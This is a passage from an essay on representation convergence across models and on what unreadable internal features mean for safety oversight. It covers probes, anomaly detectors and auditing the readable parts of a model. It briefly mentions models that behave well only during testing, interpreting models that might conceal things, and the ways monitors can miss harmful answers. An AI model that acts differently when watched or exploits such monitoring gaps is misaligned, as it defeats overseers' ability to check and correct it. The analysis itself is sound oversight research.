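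Later researchers disagree about what converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider models give higher scores by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled one model's inputs to break the pairing and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, scores based on the whole arrangement of points mostly stopped rising with model size. Larger models still agreed more on which items are close neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that this contrast arises partly because some measures compare relations between items and others compare distances.

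Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend kept its original direction when they compared layers at a fixed depth. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges remains an open question.

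Agreement can also arise without learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that model width inflates this family of scores, so the exact values deserve caution. But high similarity between random networks is unsurprising, because they receive the same text, and the SAE experiments on random networks showed that the words remain recognisable several layers later.

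Even a perfect match between two models would not make their features readable. Two copies of the same model match perfectly, however obscure their features are. If two different models placed every pair of texts the same distance apart, any direction in one would have a counterpart in the other. Labels would then carry over between the models, but a direction no one could label in one would be just as hard to label in the other. Similarity scores compare models only with each other, so they can't show whether anyone understands what the models share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the scores don't establish what a representation is about either.

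Convergence on reality might take models further from human concepts, because reality contains patterns that people haven't discovered. Hewitt and colleagues argue similarly in a position paper that machines may have become more like people while catching up with them, but that a machine that goes beyond human ability probably needs some concepts that people lack. AlphaZero is a partial example, since it rediscovered many human ideas and then developed plans that surprised world champions. Huh and colleagues also point out that developers often try to imitate human reasoning. Some of the resemblance between models and people may therefore reflect the developers' aims, and other kinds of intelligence might not share it.

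If independently trained models share a structure that random networks lack, the structure is less likely to be noise, and researchers have more reason to try to describe it.

### The argument for concern about oversight

Unreadable features would matter most to people who want to check whether a model is safe. Barez and colleagues warn of a growing gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. Behavioural tests can miss a model that acts well only during testing, so many researchers hope to inspect the internals as well. Reading what a model writes while it works on a problem is also becoming a weaker check, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

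The argument for concern has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To check a model by its internals, people must be able to read them.
2. The parts that people cannot read affect the model's behaviour.
3. A check of the readable parts can therefore miss something that matters.

The first premise is too strong, since some checks don't require reading individual features. Researchers can train a classifier, often called a probe, to detect a state such as the model representing an answer as false. The probe may use hundreds of directions that nobody can describe. However, people have to supply labelled examples, which they can do only for states they can already recognise. A probe can also learn quirks of its examples, as the classifier for lasting emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done.

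Anomaly detectors avoid the need for labels by flagging activity that is unusual for the model. However, harmful behaviour that was common when researchers recorded the model's normal activity won't look unusual, and most unusual activity is harmless. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful answers and 1% of the others. Fewer than one in 100 alarms would be genuine. Someone would have to check the alarms, and knowing why the detector flagged each answer would help. Probes and detectors can therefore do part of the job without a full reading of the model's internals, but a weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that people need some way to interpret those internals to find problems they did not anticipate.

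The second premise is true of at least some parts. Deng and colleagues' badly labelled components changed the model's answers. SAEs also usually leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so some of what the model uses may not appear in any feature. This matters less if the effects are small, and the unreadable remainder might be mostly noise or details with little influence. For example, removing unstable features did relatively little harm to GPT-2's predictions, although unstable features are not necessarily unreadable.

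According to *The Standard Interpretable Model*, checking the readable parts of a model would be enough if its output stayed the same whenever the concepts people understand stayed the same. For example, if a model identifies an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should make no difference. Researchers can test this in a language model by holding the readable features constant, replacing everything else with activity from other texts, and measuring how much the output changes.

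A good average result on this test would be only partly reassuring. Suppose the readable features account for 95% of the output on average. The other 5% could be a slight influence on every answer or complete control over one answer in 20. If those answers included the ones about disabling a safety system, the average would hide the behavior the test was meant to detect. Researchers would need to report the largest changes as well as the average, and to include the situations that worry them most.

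Models that describe activation vectors in words might make more of a language model's internals readable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests such models on sums like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should give "queen". When the model described the resulting vector at the most informative position, it named the expected word in 80–87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. At another position, it named none of the words.

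This is useful evidence that a model can report content that nobody has labelled. But every target in the test was an ordinary word, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a concept that people don't have. Using models to check each other's explanations is also risky. The word "lack" produced short answers in both Gemma and Gemini, so a second model would have approved it as a description even though it would have told most people very little. Explanations must ultimately be tested by whether they help people predict what the model will do. If the interpreting model might conceal something, its explanations also need independent checks.

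These replies weaken the argument but don't defeat it, because the conclusion claims only that a check can miss something. What auditors should do depends on why the remaining parts are unreadable. If the parts only lack labels, auditors need more labelling and better examples. If the concepts are unfamiliar, auditors need training, much as Schut and colleagues trained grandmasters. If some concepts are beyond what people can learn, auditors will have to rely on detectors, behavioural tests and limits on what the model is allowed to do. Auditors can start before they know which case applies, by scrambling the unread parts and recording which answers change the most.
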